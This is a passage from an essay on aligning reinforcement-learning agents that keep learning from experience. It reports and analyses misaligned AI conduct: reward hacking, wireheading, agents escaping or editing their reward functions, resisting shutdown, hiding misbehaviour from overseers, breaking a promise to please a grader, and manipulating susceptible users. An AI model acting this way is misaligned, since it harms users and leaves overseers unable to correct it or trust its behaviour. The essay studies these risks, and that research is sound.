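Learning then corrects the mistake, though not always at once, because each update usually moves the estimate only part of the way toward the actual result. If each update moves it a tenth of the way, a plan estimated at 13 that earns nothing drops to 11.7, then 10.5, then 9.5. The agent tries the plan three times before going back to the familiar one, which might mean three bad nights for a user.

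Some plans can't be corrected once an agent has carried them out. Steven Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the examples of an agent that copies itself to an outside computer or edits its own reward function. The reward function might well penalise an escape, but only after the agent had escaped. Byrnes has worked for years on aligning RL agents, meaning getting them to pursue what their designers intend. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will come from such agents, but he thinks nobody knows how to align them.

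Byrnes takes his clearest example from people, whose brains he regards as running RL algorithms. An addictive drug would trigger a large reward, yet many people refuse to try one because they don't want to become addicted. Their value function gives the plan a low score, so they never take the drug and the reward function never scores it. Some people go further and in effect edit their reward function to agree with their value function. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. We approve of this because we see it from the person's side, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent that avoids what it was built to seek and interferes with the mechanism that should correct it.

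The example is imperfect because a value function should also count later rewards. Addiction causes a great deal of misery, so refusing the drug may partly reflect an accurate forecast of those rewards. A better test would be a drug that guaranteed lifelong pleasure with no ill effects. Someone who refused that drug would have a value function that had diverged from their reward function.

If an agent fails because it predicts badly, a better world model should make it more reliable. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that if the agent's scores are systematically biased, better predictions can make things worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

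### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues say it occurs when an agent in a new situation has the abilities the intended task requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The agent doesn't have to represent a goal internally, and the reward function doesn't have to be flawed, as it is in specification gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that goal misgeneralization and specification gaming can occur in the same system.

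*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first demonstrations. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid monsters and obstacles. It earns a reward only by reaching a coin, which during training was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

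They then examined the agent's value function. It gave high scores to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference, even though only the coin had ever produced a reward. The part of the agent that chose its moves had learned something different. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot its value function rated highest. An agent that planned with this value function would presumably have stopped at the wall and also missed the coin.

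An agent that ignores the coin might just be broken, so Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to check. Their method estimates the probability that a path came from an agent pursuing some reward rather than a device following a fixed routine. In a small grid, that probability was 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 for a path that began in an unfamiliar place and got stuck.

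In another of their games, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but only the chests brought reward. The researchers trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was worth having, and then reversed the proportions. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The last section explained why an agent might seek resources because they serve its goal, but this agent had come to seek them for their own sake, even when they didn't serve its goal.

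More varied training fixes many of these failures. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere. Extra experience may help even without reward. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent using a method called ACE learned to go for the coin by continuing to train in the altered levels without reward information.

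This is encouraging for experiential agents, since the world is far more varied than a video game. But the researchers knew which variation was missing because they had removed it. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout any period of training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and nobody can list them all. They also say they designed many of their examples to fail, so the experiments show that agents can learn wrong goals but not how often they will.

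Running for longer can also put an agent in a new situation. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it around a grid. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed one monster each. An agent trained in episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters nearby, so it learned to favour shields. In a test lasting 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept gathering shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps had seen what happens after the monsters are gone, and they behaved well.

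### What happened to the trees

Most of these agents had stopped learning before the researchers tested them. An experiential agent never stops, so the experiment that bears most closely on it is one in which Shah and colleagues let an agent learn in a single unbroken run with no resets. The agent lived on a ten-by-ten grid with ten trees and earned a reward of 1 for each tree it cut down. New trees grew at random, and they grew faster when more trees were standing. The formula in the paper gives these rates:

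| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.8% | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 22.4% | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 8.7% | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

The best long-term policy is to cut freely when trees are plentiful and hold back when they are scarce. At first the agent moved at random and rarely cut anything. As it learned to cut, its reward rose. It was still too clumsy to clear the grid, so cutting faster always increased its reward. Its experience up to then fitted the goal of cutting as fast as possible just as well as the goal of cutting sustainably. Once it was good enough to cut down the last tree, in most cases it did, and it then got almost no reward for a long time.

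Learning did eventually correct the agent. It first stopped cutting when only one to three trees were left, and the trees and the reward recovered. By the end it left the trees almost alone until there were seven or more. The same pattern appeared with other random starting points. But the recovery depended on trees being able to regrow on a bare grid (the last row of the table). When the researchers set the chance of that to zero in other runs, the agent again cut down every tree and never recovered.

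The agent also had an advantage no real-world agent would have. It learned from 256 copies of the grid running at once. Even if every copy was bare, a tree would reappear in one of them about every 3,900 steps on average. An agent with only one copy would have to wait about a million steps for another tree to learn from.

It is debatable whether this is a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues say only that one can view it that way, and a critic could answer that the agent didn't know what happens to a bare forest. The agent had no world model. With the kind that Silver and Sutton want, it might have foreseen the collapse if it had worked out how trees grow before it reached the last one, and if its value function gave a low score to a bare grid it had never seen.

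### When continued learning repairs a goal

In many everyday cases, continued learning should work well. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that learned to schedule a woman's social life before the pandemic, and acquired the goal of booking restaurants rather than arranging for her to see friends wherever she preferred. When the pandemic comes, it keeps suggesting restaurants, and even tells her falsely that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. A frozen system would keep doing this indefinitely, but one that kept learning would lose reward whenever she cancelled or complained, and would probably change. Silver and Sutton describe this kind of adaptation when they say that an experiential agent could notice that it is distressing people.

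The same research group's work with an agent called MEDAL-ADR shows how much the updates matter. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could learn during training by following an expert. When the researchers then paired it with a bot that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Its observations included the negative rewards it was getting, but its training had stopped and it didn't change course. If it had still been learning, those penalties would have begun to weaken the habit.

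However, learning from reward can correct a goal only if that goal lowers the agent's reward. If the coin had always stayed at the right-hand end of the level, the CoinRun agent would have had no pressure to pursue coins, however long it trained. The more serious case is the agent from the last section that behaves well only to avoid penalties. It gets as much reward as an agent with the intended goal, so further training would not correct its goal.

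An agent might also prevent its developers from correcting it. Byrnes says that RL researchers today train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like it, turn it off, change something and try again. He expects this to keep working for quite a while and to produce increasingly impressive and profitable agents. It would fail once an agent could plan around the programmers' intervention as it would any other obstacle, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such an agent might hide its intentions while it gathered resources. Byrnes thinks the change would come rather sharply, but it could also be gradual. If agents first resisted correction clumsily, their developers would have some warning.

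Developers could keep old copies of the agent and go back to one if the current version went wrong. This would restore the agent's earlier goals, but it wouldn't bring back the forest, and it would achieve little if the agent had already copied itself elsewhere.

Continual learning also makes an agent harder to test. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes learning what to aim for from acting on it. A system with a training cut-off stops learning when people start to use it, but a continual learner keeps learning as it acts. Its goals can therefore drift after a safety test, and the results may no longer apply. The tree-cutting agent went from indifference to greed to restraint while its reward function stayed the same. An inspector who checked its reward just before the collapse would have found it higher than ever. The later drift towards restraint was an improvement, so drift isn't always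 bad, but someone has to keep checking the agent. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes treats open-ended learning as a source of severe alignment problems separate from goal misgeneralization.

### Does reward itself become the goal?

So far the unintended goals have been things in the world, such as keys, trees or the end of a level. An agent could also come to pursue the reward signal itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would if it had to learn its goal from the rewards it receives.

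To illustrate their argument, suppose the health agent gets a higher reward whenever the user's resting heart rate falls. It could conclude that the reward depends on the user's heart or on the number the sensor sends. Both ideas fit all its data as long as the sensor works. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the idea that the sending of the reward is what counts. But the agent can test the two ideas by feeding in a false reading. If the reward rises, the agent has found a more dependable source of reward than exercise advice, and it has a reason to stop anyone from cutting off that source. RL researchers call getting reward this way wireheading.

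The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at thinking of explanations for what it observes, and it must weigh the benefits and drawbacks of an experiment sensibly. It mustn't have a strong built-in bias against the idea that the signal is what counts, and it must be able to test that idea without giving up much. Its actions must also be varied enough to make interference possible, which, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes, isn't true of a system with a restricted set of actions. Since people would presumably try to stop it, an advanced agent must also be likely to beat a less capable opponent in any game that it can win. Cohen and Hutter accept these assumptions and conclude, in an article for The Decoder, that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's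 survival. The paper also raises concerns about each of several ways to avoid the problem, including imitation learning and the short-sightedness that MONA later put into practice.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes an easily missed premise of this argument, that the agent is trying to get reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is presumably processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the reward strengthens habits concerned with rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no reason to seize it, because training has never strengthened a habit of pursuing the button. A clever robot may even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about the button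 instead of the rubbish. This last step assumes that agents with many different goals would tend to protect those goals from change, which philosophers dispute.

Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for having many descendants but produced people who care about food, friends and love. He grants that Cohen and colleagues' conclusion would hold for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, but he doesn't think training would produce anything like it.

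His argument has a narrower scope than its title suggests. In a note added in 2023, Turner said the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without having it plan with a world model. He thinks the main lessons carry over to other methods, but he expects the choice of method to affect which goals an agent acquires. The writer Gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms, according to a forum question about their dispute, *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The dispute covers the agents that Silver and Sutton propose, because they choose plans by estimated future reward. This makes them more like Hutter's theoretical agent than the robot with the bin is. But they have to learn that estimate, and in CoinRun a learned estimate had come to assign high value to a wall.

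Turner's view is therefore less reassuring about these agents than it first appears. If he is right, the health agent will pursue whatever its training happened to reinforce, and it probably won't seize its own sensor just to improve the reading. But we don't yet know what its training would reinforce.

### When reward-seeking pays

Turner conceded that an agent trained on many different tasks might learn to think about reward, because that is what the tasks have in common. *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this idea into a mathematical toy model. In the model, the system approaches each task either by reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it, or by relying on a skill specific to the task. Training makes the more successful approach more frequent, and the system gets better at whichever approach it uses.

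On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more successful and the specific skill improves slowly, or if reward-seeking improves very quickly. Adding tasks can favor reward-seeking, because the habit of asking what the grader will check helps with both sorting numbers and writing a sonnet, while skill at sorting is of little use for the sonnet. If this habit transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, and gives an advantage on average, reward-seeking will dominate given enough variety. A system that rarely thinks about reward at the start needs more variety, and each tenfold drop in that starting frequency multiplies the number of tasks required by about the same factor.

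The model has no empirical support yet, and the post advises readers not to take its details too seriously. For example, the model assumes that getting better at a task doesn't help a system that is also thinking about reward. One commenter objected that if reward-seeking depends on the specific skills too, training may not favor the extra reasoning. The model also doesn't predict that a reward-seeker will behave badly. In an unfamiliar situation, a reward-seeker might work out what a good grader would want and do that.

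If the hypothesis is right, it matters a good deal for Silver and Sutton's general assistant. The assistant's reward function would change with each user's goals, so it could be based on heart rate for one user and Spanish exam results for another. Its tasks would have little in common except the process that issues the reward.

### Evidence from a language model

The best recent evidence on reward-seeking comes from language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in an RL run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. A model that aims to please its grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two, the researchers, from OpenAI and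 the testing organisation Apollo Research, changed what the model believed about the grader.

The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on fabricated documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who value honesty. The other set reversed the two. They didn't put these claims in the prompt, because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

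| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second experiment used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little during the run when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, so later versions probably weren't just more responsive to fabricated documents. Højmark and colleagues also compared the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with versions that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. The average shift towards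 the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the ones trained to cheat.

These results show that ordinary RL can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks earns reward. They don't show that reward has become its ultimate goal, since a model protecting some other goal would behave the same way. They also don't quite refute Turner, who defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing its task, because in the promise experiment the model completed its task by breaking the promise. One transcript comes closer to his definition. A user asked for an odd number, but the model saw that the grader rewarded even ones and gave an even number. The researchers say they picked such transcripts for effect. Turner now considers direct reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a language model already knows about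 reward when its RL begins. He still doesn't expect ordinary RL to produce a true reward optimiser spontaneously.

That head start is one reason language models may be more prone to the problem. They have been trained on text about graders, rewards and cheating AI systems before their first RL task. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes the related point that the strategies a model tries first can determine which ones RL strengthens. An agent that learned everything from its own experience, as Silver's company intends, would have to discover its reward process for itself.

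Goal misgeneralization can also happen without RL. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of a model asking for the values of two unknown variables and then working out a sum. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had learned the goal of asking at least one question. RL agents and language models can both learn a goal that merely coincided with the intended one. But a language model in ordinary use keeps the goal it had when its training ended, so developers can study the model before release and replace it with a corrected version.

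Reward-seeking would also take a different form in an experiential agent. For a language model, it mostly means guessing what a grader will check, and the grader is usually gone once training ends. Højmark and colleagues worry about what a reward-seeking model will do then, with no approval left to pursue. An experiential agent would keep receiving reward for as long as it ran. This might make its behaviour easier to predict, but the agent would always have something to gain by controlling the source of the reward. A health agent that can operate its user's devices might be able to reach that source.

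## Can rewards drawn from the world and adjusted by users keep such an agent in check?

Silver and Sutton don't expect designers to choose the right reward function the first time. They want users to correct it while the agent works, so that a mistaken goal never lasts long. Many of the classic arguments for catastrophe rest on the assumption that an agent keeps pursuing its original goal after people have recognised it as a mistake. If this kind of correction worked, that assumption would no longer hold.

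### A reward function with two levels

Silver and Sutton list many measurements from the world that could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results, energy consumption, hunger and the number of likes. For a general assistant, they propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and combines such signals into a single number, the reward. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken.

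Users also say how satisfied they are, and their answers retune the network. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. For the fitness goal, a simple version of the lower level would be

reward = a × (drop in resting heart rate) + b × (hours of sleep) + c × (steps)

The agent treats the weights a, b and c as fixed and looks for behaviour that raises the total. The upper level adjusts the weights to make users more satisfied with the resulting behaviour. Sensor readings arrive all day, while users give feedback only occasionally, so a little of that feedback could steer a large amount of learning.

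Silver and Sutton apply the same idea to Bostrom's paperclip machine. They argue that when people showed concern, the reward function would change before the machine had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when they see someone gaming the system. On Google DeepMind's podcast, Silver described a system whose overall goal is human well-being and which would switch to a different combination of signals as soon as its paperclips began to distress people. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers. The paper says only that trial and error can "often" correct a bad reward function and that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

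### How to score well without better health

Researchers also call reward hacking "specification gaming." Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, mentions a well-known case from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The agent was supposed to follow the course, but it collected points by spinning in circles while on fire.

An agent could game all three fitness signals similarly. Exercise lowers resting heart rate, but so do beta blockers, a common heart medicine. A sedative can lengthen sleep. Steps are the easiest to fake, and Byrnes gives the example of taking the tracker off the user and attaching it to a paint shaker.

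User satisfaction would often catch such tricks, since most people would complain about the paint shaker. But the agent could also raise satisfaction without improving health, by flattering the user, setting easy targets, or asking for a rating only on mornings after the user has slept well.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two levels interact. It leaves out heart rate for simplicity, so the reward is daily steps, in thousands, plus b times the hours of sleep. The agent has three options.

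| What the agent does | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Reward if b = 1 | Reward if b = 4 | User's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches moderately | 8 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 38 | 7 |
| Wakes the user at five for long walks | 14 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 36 | 3 |
| Recommends sleeping pills every night | 7 | 10 | 17 | 47 | 8 |

With b at 1, the agent chooses the early walks. The exhausted user complains, and the upper level raises b to 4. The correction works as Silver and Sutton hope in one respect, because the walks now earn less than moderate coaching. But the new weight also gives sleeping pills the highest reward of the three options. The user feels rested, doesn't yet know about dependence, and gives the agent its highest rating, so the upper level makes no further correction.

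No other value of b would help, because moderate coaching beats the walks only if b is above 3 and the pills only if b is below 0.4. The designer would have to add a term to the formula, such as a penalty for medication, either by thinking of it in advance or after the harm showed.

The agent's horizon matters here too. The user's rating isn't part of the reward in this example, so a short-sighted agent has no reason to care about it. An agent that looks months ahead could work out that complaints change the weights, which would give it a reason to care what the user says. If it scores plans by the reward it will receive, it gains from a complaint about lost sleep, because raising b from 1 to 4 lifts its best score from 19.5 to 47. If it scores plans by its present weights, it has a reason to prevent any complaint that might change them.

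Silver and Sutton note that their proposal can also be seen as making user feedback the agent's overall objective, with the measured signals as a means of reaching it. The agent then has a direct incentive to influence the user. Byrnes objects that such an agent could get more reward by forcing people to give good ratings, or by changing people so that they rate it well.

### Byrnes's objection to the whole menu

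The sleeping-pill example has one adjustable weight. Byrnes imagines an upper level that adjusts a hundred weights, attached to anything from body mass index to company profits, according to how often people press a "good" or a "bad" button. He calls the resulting set of reward functions "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if all of them lead to dangerous behaviour, a better method of choosing among them doesn't help.

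Byrnes's examples become more extreme as the agent becomes more powerful. An agent with a fitness reward could force the user to do cardio forever and stop anyone from turning it off. If the reward depended on a Spanish exam in five years, the agent could make copies of itself to earn or steal money around the world, in case it needed the money, and then bribe or threaten the examiner. If the designer subtracted points for signs of human distress, the agent would have a reason to suppress those signs. Byrnes invites Silver to write down any reward function meant to make an agent care about human well-being, and promises to explain how an agent could game it.

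This argument is a challenge rather than a proof, and its worst examples assume an agent that can overpower or outwit everyone around it. A health agent that can only send messages has to keep its user's goodwill, so a rough reward with frequent corrections may be good enough. But Silver and Sutton want agents that discover strategies no person would think of, and designers can't write penalties for those strategies in advance.

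Making the reward short-term would remove much of the motive for these schemes. Byrnes rejects this option because, like MONA, it gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He regretfully agrees with them that powerful AI probably needs long-term goals.

Silver and Sutton also expect an experiential agent to recognise when it is causing distress and to change its behaviour. Byrnes thinks recognising distress is different from minding it. In his example, someone who sees a man queue and come away with ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives them a reason to queue only if they already want some. Similarly, an agent could learn exactly what upsets its user without acquiring any reason to avoid it.

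Most people do have such a reason, and Byrnes attributes it to social drives built into the brain's reward function. He says nobody knows how to write those drives as code, and a formula made of heart rate and steps contains nothing like them. He expects an agent without them to cooperate in the 95% of situations where cooperation benefits it and to see no point in cooperating in the other 5%.

Byrnes may be too confident about the 5%. The key-collecting agent in the last section came to gather keys it had no use for, although only chests had ever brought it reward. An agent rewarded for years for keeping people comfortable might likewise come to value their comfort for its own sake. Byrnes accepts that errors in the reward function and errors in what the agent learns from it could cancel out, but he considers this unlikely. He thinks a reward function that would produce a capable and compassionate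 agent probably exists, but that nobody has found it and developers can make a great deal of money without finding it.

### When users' approval becomes the reward

Language models provide some evidence about rewards based on feedback, because developers have trained them on it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues used RL to train small language models on the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. One urged a user recovering from addiction to take a small dose of methamphetamine. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

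Ordinary monitoring could easily miss this. If 98 of 100 users rate an agent at 7 and manipulation raises the other two users' ratings from 7 to 10, the average rises to 7.06. A developer who read fifty conversations chosen at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing none from the affected users.

Williams and colleagues also tried continued safety training and using another model to filter out harmful answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler. The researchers built the susceptibility into their simulated users, so the experiment shows what RL can do with such users but not how common they are.

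A milder form of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

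The fault had received good ratings, and the upper level of Silver and Sutton's proposal could fail in the same way. The correction came from outside the rating system, after the public complained and because OpenAI was free to restore the old model. Silver and Sutton could fairly count the episode as a success for trial and error, since a bad reward did limited damage and OpenAI quickly removed it. But GPT-4o did nothing to prevent its replacement, and their case depends on whether an agent with long-term goals would also do nothing.

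### Watching, switching off and editing

Byrnes thinks such rewards would not keep the agent in check. Researchers can fix the burning boat by switching it off and editing its training, for example by adding waypoints to the reward or deleting the objects that earned it points. But as the last section explained, he expects such corrections to fail once an agent can plan around them. The upper level of Silver and Sutton's proposal works in much the same way, with users' ratings in place of the researcher's judgement. It also fails if the agent can control what people see.

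Warnings might come first, such as an agent that tries to conceal something and does it badly. Byrnes doubts that they would help much, because he expects developers to train the warning sign away and congratulate themselves on solving the problem. An example with invented numbers shows the danger. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 versions of an agent, of which 600 do what the developer intends, 300 misbehave openly, and 100 misbehave only when they predict that nobody will notice. Discarding the 300 reduces the proportion of bad agents from 40% to about 14%, which is real progress, but all the remaining bad agents are ones that hide their misbehavior.

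Byrnes's prediction is partly about how developers will behave. He assumes that commercial developers who catch an agent in a failed deception will usually patch it and carry on, although they could stop to investigate and might learn how the deception arose.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay raised the more hopeful possibility that developers will have to solve specification gaming before they can build extremely capable agents, because an agent that constantly games its rewards isn't very useful. The solution would then be available for safety too. Byrnes partly agrees. He expected AI companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 soon and without new ideas, because training can penalise flagrant lying and cheating just as it penalises wrong answers in mathematics. But he, like Silver and Sutton, is concerned with later systems in which RL plays a much larger part. Commercial pressure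 also leads companies to fix only the faults that customers or developers notice.

### Penalising only what people can see

Byrnes developed this point later in 2025, in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. He calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world, not on the agent's thoughts. Heart rate, profit, exam results and users' ratings are all rewards of this kind. Such a reward can penalise theft only if somebody detects it.

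Suppose an agent gains 10 points for a theft and loses 100 if it is caught. Stealing then raises its expected score whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%. The agent learns not to steal when it is likely to be caught, but it also gains from any skill that makes detection less likely. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 1% and makes concealment even more valuable.

An agent could still generalise from these penalties to a real aversion to stealing, as many children seem to. Byrnes believes that people can do this because the human reward function isn't behaviourist. We can feel guilt or pride about things that nobody else will ever know about. In a note to his reply to Silver and Sutton, he suggests that something in the brain probes what a person is planning and feeds the result into the reward.

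Developers might imitate this with interpretability tools, methods for working out what a neural network is computing. A tool that recognised a plan to deceive could trigger a penalty before the agent acted on it. But the agent might learn to plan in a form the tool doesn't recognise. Such a tool would also be harder to build for the agents Silver and Sutton describe, because they expect these agents to stop thinking in human language.

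### Why an uncertain agent might accept shutdown

The best argument for correction concerns a different sort of agent, which wants what its user wants but isn't sure what that is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues analysed such an agent in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to let it proceed or switch it off.

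Let U be the plan's value to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a range of guesses. Acting at once is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), because the person will stop the plan whenever U is negative. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

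Suppose a health agent is considering a strict diet that will either help or harm the user by 10. The last column shows what happens if the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

| Agent's confidence that the diet will help | Act at once | Ask a person who is always right | Ask a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

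If the stakes are equal, the agent does better by asking the person whenever it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. This would make the agent corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction or shutdown, without a special rule about off switches. It would have no reason to disable the switch, because the switch keeps it from acting against its own goals.

But the incentive weakens as the agent learns. After watching a user for years, an agent might be 95% confident about the diet, and it would then no longer consult a person who is wrong one time in ten. The user loses nothing if that confidence is justified, but otherwise the agent will ignore the off switch when the user needs it.

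Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programming error can produce this false confidence. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory of robots that learn what people want by interacting with them.) Suppose the programmers built the health agent to consider only two goals a user might have, losing weight or building stamina. A hard training plan is worth 10 if the goal is weight loss and 4 if it is stamina. The user has a heart condition that makes the plan's true value −50, but neither hypothesis allows for that. When the user reaches for the off switch, the agent can only conclude that the user is making a mistake, because the plan is good under both hypotheses. It therefore calculates that carrying on is better than shutting down. Further observation won't correct it, because the truth isn't among the possibilities it considers.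 Carey argued that shutdown ought to rest on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small component that engineers can verify.

The robot in the off-switch game also treats feedback differently from the agent that Silver and Sutton describe. It takes the person's reaction as evidence about a goal that stays the same whatever the person says. Forcing someone to approve would spoil that evidence and gain the robot nothing. For an agent that pursues whatever reward the network issues, the user's reaction helps determine its future reward, so forced approval works as well as sincere approval. Developers could try to build an agent that treats ratings as evidence, and Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't rule this out. But they would have to specify the range of things that users might want, which raises Carey's problem.

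### Learning in simulated worlds

Silver has endorsed the statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and he said on the podcast that making adaptable rewards safe would take an enormous amount of research. Sutton has sounded less worried. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked whether AIs were threatening us and said, "They don't even exist yet." Byrnes replied that Sutton and Silver had just written a paper full of reasoning, much of it good, about AIs that don't exist yet. He also complained that Silver had given far less thought to making rewards safe than to AlphaGo, and urged him to publish pseudocode for a reward function so others could look for faults.

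Ineffable Intelligence has disclosed little that would answer him. Huang and Lin describe in their announcement how the company's agent will learn, but they don't mention how anyone would correct it. When Kahn reported on its new cofounders in September 2026, the company confirmed the hires and declined to comment further.

The available details suggest that much of the training will take place in simulation. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". The company has also advertised a technical post in London called "Simulated Universes", according to the Fast AI Jobs listing *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*. The job title fits what the investors describe, though it doesn't establish what research the company plans to do.

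Simulation has advantages for safety. An agent that cuts down every tree in a simulated forest does no harm, and its developers can restart the world with a better reward function. They can also leave an off switch or a reward sensor within the agent's reach and see what it does. These tests would be most informative for agents that don't know they are in a simulation, because an agent that knows might behave well only there. Even an agent that doesn't know might have learned a goal that fits the simulation but fails outside it, as the CoinRun agent's goal did when the coin moved.

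Silver and Sutton describe the slowness of drug trials and other physical experiments as a natural brake on how fast an agent can improve. Simulation would also weaken this brake, which in any case does not limit which goals the agent acquires.

The two-level proposal needs people who show when they are unhappy, which is hard to provide in a simulated world. If the simulation contains no people, the upper level has no feedback to use. Programmers could add simulated people, but these would react as the programmers guessed real people would, and such guesses are a form of the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to escape. The programmers could instead base the simulated people on records of real ones, but those records would be human data, which the company plans to do without, according to Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience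 even though its experience includes people, so real users could join after the simulated stage. By then the agent might be very capable, with a value function formed in a world where its actions never upset anyone.

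## What safety do language models gain from imitating people, and would experiential agents lose it?

An agent that learns without human data would not be limited to what people have already worked out, but it would also miss what the data contain about how people treat each other. Byrnes thinks imitation is the main reason today's language models are mostly helpful and honest. He expects agents that learn only from reward to see people as just another mechanism in their environment, to use or manipulate whenever a plan requires it.

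### How text becomes behaviour

When the next letter in a pretraining passage is "a", training makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context. A freshly pretrained model's predictions therefore serve directly as its outputs. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because he thinks nothing like it happens in a brain. Your brain predicts sounds when you listen to somebody talk, but to talk yourself, it has to send commands to the muscles of your mouth and throat, and there is no simple way to convert predicted sounds into those commands.

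Byrnes argues that people imitate each other because they want to. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A pretrained model imitates without needing such a motive. It continues a friendly exchange in a friendly way because such text usually continues that way. Friendly text on the internet is also rarely the first step of a ruthless plot, so the model's friendly text is rarely the first step of one.

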